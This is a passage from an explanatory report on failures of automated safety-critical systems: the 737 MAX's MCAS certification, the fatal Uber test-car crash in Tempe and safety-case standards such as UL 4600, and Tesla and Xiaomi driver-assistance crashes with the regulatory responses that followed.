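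Most of this was a failure of validation. The mistakes were in the requirements, which let MCAS rely on one sensor and repeat its command without limit, and in the belief that pilots would compensate for both. On the accident flights, MCAS worked as designed when it read a sensor value above the threshold, trimmed the nose down, waited five seconds after the pilots' correction and did it again. More testing against the requirements would not have exposed these mistakes. Nor would the tracing required for aviation software, because code and tests can be correctly linked to a wrong requirement.

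Verification also failed on the MAX. Boeing intended every aircraft to have an alert that warned when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software activated it only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional indicator. A check of the software against its requirements should have caught this mismatch. A working alert might have helped Lion Air's mechanics find the bad sensor, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

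### Delegation or a wrong assumption

The FAA lets manufacturers do part of the certification work on its behalf. Under an organization designation authorization, selected employees of a company check that its designs comply with the rules. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, because the company seeking the certificate pays these employees. Congress had nonetheless been pressing for more delegation. A law that took effect in 2018, in the same month that Lion Air 610 crashed, directed the FAA to streamline certification, partly by making full use of delegation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

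Critics of the FAA see the crashes as a failure of oversight. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the agency's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times that the Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA had failed to catch the problem (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

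The NTSB found Boeing's assumption about pilots consistent with the FAA's regulations and flight test guide, which told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to trim away heavy control forces. Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models. An FAA engineer doing the assessment with the same guide could easily have rated the hazard "major" too. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the processes for checking assumptions about pilots needed improvement.

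The critics' view still has some merit. The FAA's rules already required safety analyses to consider the warnings a crew would receive. Its guidance let manufacturers assume that crews would respond correctly, partly because manufacturers were supposed to have shown that those warnings minimised crew errors. A sceptical reviewer could have asked under the existing rules what else a faulty sensor would trigger in the cockpit, and someone outside Boeing may have been more likely to ask.

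On this evidence, the main fault looks like the assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It was written into the regulator's own guidance, so it would have applied whoever did the paperwork, though delegation made it less likely that anyone would challenge it. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to recheck assessments on other airliners that relied on the same assumption. If those rechecks found the same problem as often in assessments that FAA staff had reviewed themselves as in delegated ones, the case against delegation would be considerably weaker.

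### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. The redesigned MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, and a false reading can trigger it only once. Boeing also limited its command so that pilots can overcome it with the control column. When the two sensors disagree, MCAS can't identify the faulty one, but it can stay off because the aircraft needs it only at unusually high angles of attack. This approach would be harder to apply to a system that had to keep working through a sensor failure.

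In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), parts of which seem to describe MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a crew command, and about any handling problem that the aircraft needs software to correct. Flight manuals must describe such systems and what to do when they fail. A company that knowingly breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of an airliner programme.

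If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the Act bars the FAA from delegating compliance findings or the review of safety assessments, except for routine tasks, until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. This restriction depends on how severe a failure could be, and Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as only major. An optimistic assumption about pilots could therefore lower a feature's rating and keep it outside the restriction. Another provision partly addresses this problem. It orders the FAA to require new safety assessments, using realistic pilot response times, for significant changes to existing airliners, and to ensure appropriate review of changes rated major or worse.

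Congress also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could approve new airliner types only if they had a crew-alerting system that helped pilots decide what to deal with first. When the deadline arrived in December 2022, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, provided that Boeing improved their angle-of-attack data and gave pilots a way to silence false stall warnings.

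The FAA has carried out much of the rest, often late. FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, last updated in November 2024, describes how its staff now approve or reject new members of manufacturers' certification units, and how companies must investigate and report any interference with them. The Act gave the agency 30 days to convene an expert panel on safety culture at manufacturers with delegated powers. The agency appointed the panel in January 2023, two years late, and accepted all 53 of its recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), a rule issued that April, requires manufacturers to run formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. It came more than a year behind the Act's schedule, although it also covers charter and air tour operators, which the Act had not required. The agency has also proposed adding the disclosure duties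 to its regulations.

Most of the FAA's August 2024 rule on system safety assessments comes from work done long before the MCAS crashes. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) traces the rule to advisory groups that the agency set up in the 1990s and to a final set of recommendations from 2010. The rule mainly concerns failures that go undetected and can leave an aircraft one further failure away from disaster. It also requires manufacturers to separate hazardous failures from major ones and to ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, which they already did. Europe had adopted closely matching requirements by January 2020, so the FAA expected little or no extra cost for manufacturers.

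The FAA lists four recommendations that the 2024 rule addresses, dating from 1999, 2002 and 2014. None of them is among the seven that the NTSB issued from the MAX investigations. The 2014 recommendation asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. It was issued about two years before Boeing re-evaluated MCAS and left the system's rating unchanged. The guidance that answers it came out with the 2024 rule, more than five years after the second crash. At that point, the Act's deadline for regulations on realistic pilot response times was 20 months past, and the FAA described its work on that part of the law as continuing.

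## The Uber test-car death in Tempe and the safety case

On the night of 18 March 2018, seven months before the first 737 MAX crash, a Volvo test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an automated driving system that was still under development, so an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Like the 737 MAX, the test car's design depended on a person correcting a machine within seconds. Arizona did not require the company to apply for permission or explain why its testing would be safe.

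### The last six seconds

The fullest account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

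| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
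| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and withholds braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The software couldn't calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it treated Herzberg as stationary after most changes in her classification. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or bicycle would. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction put her in front of the car, although she was walking towards its lane. The software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it classified them continuously as a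 pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Learned perception systems can be expected to misclassify some objects. In Tempe this became dangerous because Uber had designed the software to discard an object's history when its label changed. The past positions alone would have shown that something was moving across the road, even if the software could not identify it.

When the software finally detected the danger, it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the car's maximum, or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real or the operator took over. Uber chose this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The system did not warn the operator when the delay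 began. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to lessen the impact.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the withheld braking mattered less than the failed prediction. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second delay in braking began. If it had started to brake at once, within its own limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the braking would have built up slowly. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

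### The backups

The car had Volvo's emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Emergency braking prevented a collision in 17, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and its results look better than the braking system's stated limits, which were a top speed of 43 mph and a reduction of at most 28 mph for pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests car safety, also recreated the crossing on a closed course with a crash dummy. A standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly, so the factory braking system would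 probably have helped.

The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cited research showing that people become worse at spotting an automated system's failures when the failures are rare.

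Uber already had evidence that this safeguard was weak. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it rarely reviewed its cars' video unless someone had reported a problem. During the same period it went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had a tablet from Uber that made taking notes easier, but now had to do both operators' jobs.

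### The NTSB's findings and what followed

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

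Listing the operator first among the causes accurately describes the last six seconds before the crash, but it is less useful for preventing another crash. The same report describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Boeing had at least tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator, though badly, while Uber seldom watched the video it had of its operators at work.

The board made six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and to evaluate the reports. Submitting one was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had done so, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The board asked Arizona to require applications that explained how a company would manage crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review them before granting permits. It asked the association of state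 motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

NHTSA (2020) replied that March, but did not make the self-assessments compulsory. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which gives regulators information only after a crash. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the Tempe crash. By November 2019 the state had not changed its rules, so other companies could test there just as Uber had.

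Uber made many changes to its test program before the NTSB issued its report. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It had removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when the software reclassified it. In Uber's own simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and prevented the crash. Uber expected to complete its safety management system by 2024, but before then it sold its self-driving group to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

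The crash had its clearest effect on official policy in Pennsylvania. The state's transport department had already set up a task force on automated vehicles in 2016, and it published guidance on testing in July 2018, four months after the crash. Task force members told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance, which calls for a second operator or extra training for tests above 25 mph. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied.

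### What a safety case contains

The NTSB wanted companies to explain in advance how they would control the risks, and someone else to check the explanation. A safety case does this in a more structured way. The idea is much older than self-driving cars. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

UL, an American standards organisation, builds a safety case from claims, argument and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car can stop within 45 metres from 45 mph". Evidence is the material offered to support it, such as the results of 200 braking tests. The argument explains why those results justify the claim. A rebuttal is a reason the claim might be false even if the evidence is accurate, for instance that all 200 tests took place on dry roads. The company making the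 case then has to test on wet roads, restrict the car to dry roads, or explain why the difference doesn't matter.

If Uber had written a safety case for its tests in Tempe, it might have needed to support this claim: "The car yields to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, by day or night, at speeds up to 45 mph." The claim is too broad to test directly, so Uber would have divided it into smaller ones.

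| Smaller claim | Possible evidence | Rebuttal to answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. The car detects the person early enough to stop | Detection distances from track tests, including at night | Dark clothing or an obstruction shortens the distance |
| B. It predicts that the person may enter its lane | Predictions for recorded crossings | The software mistakes the person for something else |
| C. It brakes or steers away once it predicts a conflict | Braking tests and false-alarm rates | The prediction comes too late for normal braking |
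| D. If A, B or C fails, a backup prevents the collision or reduces its force | Tests of a separate emergency brake, and records of operators' attention | The brake is off, or the operator is looking elsewhere |

The argument is that the car will yield if A, B and C all hold, and that a backup, D, covers the cases where one of them doesn't. This works only if the backup doesn't tend to fail when the main system does.

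Claim A needs a number. If $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its maximum braking and $j$ the rate at which braking builds up, the car reaches full braking after $t = a/j$ seconds and stops within

$$d = vt - \frac{jt^3}{6} + \frac{(v - jt^2/2)^2}{2a}$$

The first two terms give the distance travelled while the braking builds up, and the last gives the distance at full braking. With Uber's limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³, a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) needs about 42 metres. The Tempe car detected Herzberg at about 107 metres, so claim A held that night.

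The safety case fails at claim B. The software could not assume that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, and when it reclassified a pedestrian, it discarded the earlier movement that would have shown them crossing. Uber could have discovered this without a crash. It prepared its operators for pedestrians stepping out in front of the car by training them on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians.

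The failure of claim B undermined claim C, because the prediction came too late for normal braking. Claim D was weak from the start, because the car's factory automatic braking was off and the only backup was a single operator whose attention Uber rarely checked.

UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives a shorter example, in which the car avoids pedestrians by manoeuvring around "detected pedestrians" and stopping if it can't. This works only if the car identifies pedestrians as pedestrians. That step failed in Tempe, where Uber's car detected an object but did not identify it as a pedestrian.

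### UL 4600 and whether the crash caused it

UL 4600, published on 1 April 2020, is a standard for safety cases for vehicles that operate without human supervision. Phil Koopman, its lead technical contributor, told Mobility Engineering Technology (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*) that it standardises the safety case, not the product. Most of its 281 pages list hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre marks on a freshly paved road. The standard grades these items from mandatory to recommended, and developers can skip those that don't apply to their vehicle.

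UL 4600 lets developers choose the technology. It does not require lidar, for example, but UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* says developers must argue credibly in the safety case that the installed sensors will detect and classify relevant objects. The standard also sets no minimum number of test miles. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk.

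Based on the dates, the crash could have prompted the standard. On 26 April 2018, 39 days after Herzberg's death, Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research spoke about automated vehicles at a UL event. Deborah Prince, who managed standards at UL, then began discussing a new standard with him, and a draft followed in March 2019. Mobility Engineering Technology mentions the crash in its account of the event but does not report that anyone proposed the standard because of it.

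The standard's content suggests a weaker connection. UL 4600 is meant for finished products without a human supervisor, and UL states that it does not set benchmarks for road-testing prototypes, whereas the Tempe car was a prototype with a supervisor. A standard written in response to the crash would presumably have dealt with operators looking at their phones. The industry would also have needed a way to assess driverless vehicles even without the crash. The crash may have sped up the work or made companies more willing to join it, but there is no good evidence that it led to the standard.

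The crash more visibly influenced Uber's part in the work. After Herzberg's death, the company created a separate safety department. In July 2019, it published its own safety case framework, which others could reuse. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, was one of the first members of the panel that approved UL 4600.

### Where the law requires a safety case

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case and a safety management system. Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case. They must also record safety data in each vehicle, and monitor and report on performance after sale. UN News' *New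 global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the safety management system must be audited and cover the driving system's whole life.

The draft submitted for the vote required a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records.

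The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties with different legal force. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under a 1958 agreement, whose members include Japan and Britain, a vehicle produced in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Members of the 1998 agreement put regulations into effect through their own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so the American vote did not by itself require any company to write a safety case.

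The 1958 version is not yet in force. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but a UN official told AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for this version, because the United Nations (2026) did not send governments formal notice until 30 July, and they can still decline to apply the regulation.

These rules don't appear to have come from a particular accident. Canada's representative traced the work back to about 2016, before the Tempe crash. In Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*, an official of the working party said it was normal to settle the rules first for new motoring technology. But by the time of the vote, private companies already had about 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States.

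Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves much of the approval process to regulations. The law reform bodies whose work led to the Act had recommended that companies submit a safety case. The Act makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information they require. In the United States, two bills before Congress in 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act and the BUILD America 250 Act, contain safety-case clauses.

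### Can a company argue its own case?

The developer usually writes the safety case because it knows the system best, but it also wants to put the system on the road. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by Koopman, one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that this assessor can work for the same company and mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable. The company doesn't have to show the case to the public or to any outside body. Koopman encourages developers to hire an outside assessor, but he says that even then "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

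Government approval is a better answer, since an authority can refuse a weak safety case. Under mutual recognition, however, a manufacturer could take its case to whichever authority is easiest to satisfy. Outside review can also have the same gaps as the company's own analysis, as the FAA's guidance on pilots did with the 737 MAX.

Confirmation bias is harder to deal with. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a safety case and an outside company had acted as independent adviser. The official review found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. Requiring rebuttals partly counteracts this bias, as does UL 4600's list of hazards, because people outside the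 project wrote it. Neither helps much if the author can dismiss an awkward question in a sentence, as Uber could have done by citing its ban on phones in response to the rebuttal to claim D.

Critics also object that there is no agreed pass mark. UL 4600 sets no number for "acceptably safe", and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a car matches a careful driver. The usual reply is that no test is good enough to replace judgement, although American regulators are planning competence tests. The NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of perception would be difficult to devise, and recommended assessing all the relevant safeguards together.

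A poor metric can also make testing less safe. California requires companies to report how often their test systems disengage and hand control back to the operator. Critics cited by the NTSB say a company could lower that number by letting the system continue in riskier situations. This is a reasonable argument for flexibility while the technology is changing, but regulators would still need a way to decide borderline cases.

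Monitoring after approval gives regulators firmer evidence if the company has stated in advance what would count against each claim. For claim D, Uber could have set a limit on how long an operator could look away from the road, and stopped testing if operators often exceeded it. It already had the cameras to measure this. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the first loop of the route, the operator looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

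## Driver-assistance crashes involving Tesla and Xiaomi

Uber trained and paid the people who supervised its test cars, but driver-assistance systems are supervised by ordinary drivers, usually with no preparation beyond the owner's manual. Tesla has sold two such systems in the United States. Autopilot, which it stopped offering on new cars there in January 2026, keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles junctions and traffic lights. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that began selling cars in 2024, offers a system for motorways. All three systems have been in use during fatal crashes. American authorities responded with investigations, a reporting order and a recall, while China wrote a safety standard that takes effect in January 2027.

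### Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed under it, which tore off the car's roof and killed Brown. The weather was clear, and a witness said nothing blocked either driver's view.

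NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's data. Neither Autopilot nor the separate emergency braking system detected the truck, so the car neither warned Brown nor slowed down. Investigators could not determine why detection failed, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Brown did not brake or steer either. He had last touched the controls almost two minutes earlier, to set the cruising speed 9 mph above the limit. NHTSA's reconstruction found that he could have seen the truck for at least seven seconds before the crash. At 74 mph a car covers about 230 metres in that time, which is ample room to stop.

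Autopilot monitored whether a driver was paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Above 45 mph, it waited one to five minutes before displaying a request to hold the wheel, and then sounded chimes. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of this trip and sensed Brown's hands for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed the request seven times, and each time he responded before the warnings reached the stage at which the car would have stopped.

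Tesla said in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads (roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps). The road at Williston had junctions where vehicles could cross, but Autopilot classified it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. Tesla already used road classifications to set speed limits, so it could probably have used them to switch the steering function off.

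The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long. NHTSA, which was looking for a part that did not work as designed, closed its inquiry into the same crash in January 2017 without finding a defect.

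In September 2016, Tesla shortened the wait before the first warning to two or three minutes at speeds above 45 mph, and disabled the steering function for an hour if a driver ignored three warnings. A car going 74 mph still travels about two and a half miles in two minutes. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. By February 2020, all of them except Tesla had replied.

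### Reports, a recall and a verdict

By then two more Tesla drivers had died in similar circumstances. On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Model X on Autopilot steered into the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California (NTSB, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, 2020). The driver had been playing a game on his phone. In March 2019 a Tesla in Delray Beach, Florida, lost its roof when it drove under a truck crossing its path, almost exactly as at Williston. The NTSB again cited the truck driver, the Tesla driver's inattention and Autopilot's design. This time it also blamed Tesla for failing to limit the system to suitable conditions.

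Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can give orders. Its June 2021 crash-reporting order, the Standing General Order, also covers serious crashes in which driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Before the order, the agency had learned of such crashes largely from complaints and news stories. In August 2021 it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles, starting with 11 crashes.

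The order gave investigators useful data, but much less of it is public. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash and the software version as confidential, and Tesla does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in partly redacted federal records. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash that killed a school board member, again with details redacted. Without those details, outsiders often can't tell which of Tesla's two systems was driving. Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash at the end of June 2024.

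In December 2023, the emergency-vehicle investigation led to a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. The stated defect was that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse, which brought NHTSA close to the NTSB's position on Williston. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. It sent out a software update that made visual warnings more prominent and could suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes.

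A software recall can reach almost every car, unlike the mechanical recalls that many owners ignore, but delivering the remedy doesn't show that it works. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, after finding crashes in updated cars and testing some updated cars itself. NHTSA also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse that part. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs into late 2026, lists no outcome for the inquiry.

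In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, both of whom were standing beside the vehicle. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

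Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash. The jury found him mostly to blame but also held the company responsible for giving him a system that was easy to misuse. The award compensates the victims and makes similar designs more expensive to defend, but it does not require Tesla to change anything.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

FSD has been a learned controller in the full sense since 2024, when Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on video. Drivers still had to supervise the system.

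NHTSA has two main investigations into FSD. One began in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla had started removing radar from its cars in 2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras, and had written software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later version of the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out that version, or to which cars. It also suspected that gaps in Tesla's records had hidden other crashes.

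In March 2026 the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 requests. They cover an internal document titled something like "Radar saves us" and 15 marketing claims by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出"雷达拯救我们"文件* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 快科技. NHTSA granted Tesla an extension to 23 September for eight of the requests, including the one about radar (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

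The other investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most, drivers reported that the car had run a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Some cars stopped correctly at the light and then set off while it was still red. Several did so at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, a fault that Tesla has since addressed. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the count had risen to 62 by December 2025. NHTSA is examining whether such moves happen too suddenly for any driver to supervise. If they do, better driver monitoring would not fix the problem.

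Driver inattention also remains a problem. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove past cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that it was on. If he was right, the camera Tesla now uses to monitor drivers' eyes failed to prevent him from sleeping.

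### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, killing the three university students in the car. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road, and barriers diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. Three days after the crash, Xiaomi published a timeline based on data the car had sent to the company.

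| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver has motorway assistance on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car tells the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The driver has the pedal 38% down |
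| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before impact was about 97 km/h. The driver had two to four seconds between the warning and the impact, and took over within about one second, which is quick. This version of the SU7 had no lidar, and Xiaomi said its automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. The timeline is Xiaomi's own account, though it reflects poorly on the system. Unlike the car in Williston, the SU7 detected the obstacle before hitting it, but the driver could still do little to avoid the crash.

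### Why supervision is a weak safeguard

A driver's attention tends to fall as the system becomes more reliable, because hours of watching a car drive well teach the driver that watching is unnecessary. Let $f$ be the number of dangerous mistakes the system makes per mile, and $m$ the share of them that the driver fails to correct. Then

$$\text{crashes per mile} = f \times m$$

Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its alert driver misses one in 10,000 of them. The car crashes once per million miles. An improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses one in 50, so the car crashes once every 500,000 miles, twice as often. This invented example shows only that improving the system can make crashes more frequent if the driver becomes less attentive. Nobody has measured how quickly $m$, the share of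 mistakes the driver misses, rises in ordinary use.

This effect has a limit, since $m$ cannot exceed one. A system that made one dangerous mistake in ten million miles would be safer than either of these even with its driver asleep. The difficult stage is in between, when a system drives well enough that its driver pays less attention but still needs the driver to catch its mistakes. Manufacturers have an incentive to get past this stage, and Tesla already runs a few taxis without steering wheels in Austin, Texas (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

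A late warning leaves too little time even for a driver who responds well. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), three seconds is 90 metres. With hard braking of 7 m/s², the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 64 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, which leaves 26 metres, or less than nine-tenths of a second, for the driver to look up, understand the scene and press the pedal. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds hits the obstacle at about 59 km/h. One who takes 2.5 seconds hits it at about 95 km/h.

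Manufacturers can fairly object that drivers are supposed to watch the road, not wait for a warning. An attentive driver in Anhui might have noticed signs of the roadworks well before the car detected them. But these systems are meant to take over the task that kept drivers attentive, and monitoring solves this problem only in part. A force sensor in the steering wheel detects only the driver's hands, and Brown could satisfy it with a touch every few minutes. Tesla acknowledges in its manual that its camera-based monitoring doesn't work if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Even a perfect monitor could only ensure that the driver was looking, and the driver would still have to anticipate the system's mistake.

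### China's rules

The Anhui crash caused a public outcry, and within three weeks, on 16 April 2025, China's industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of the car industry. According to a transcript seen by Reuters, the ministry told them to stop describing driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and to stop using software updates to test and improve these systems in customers' cars without official approval.

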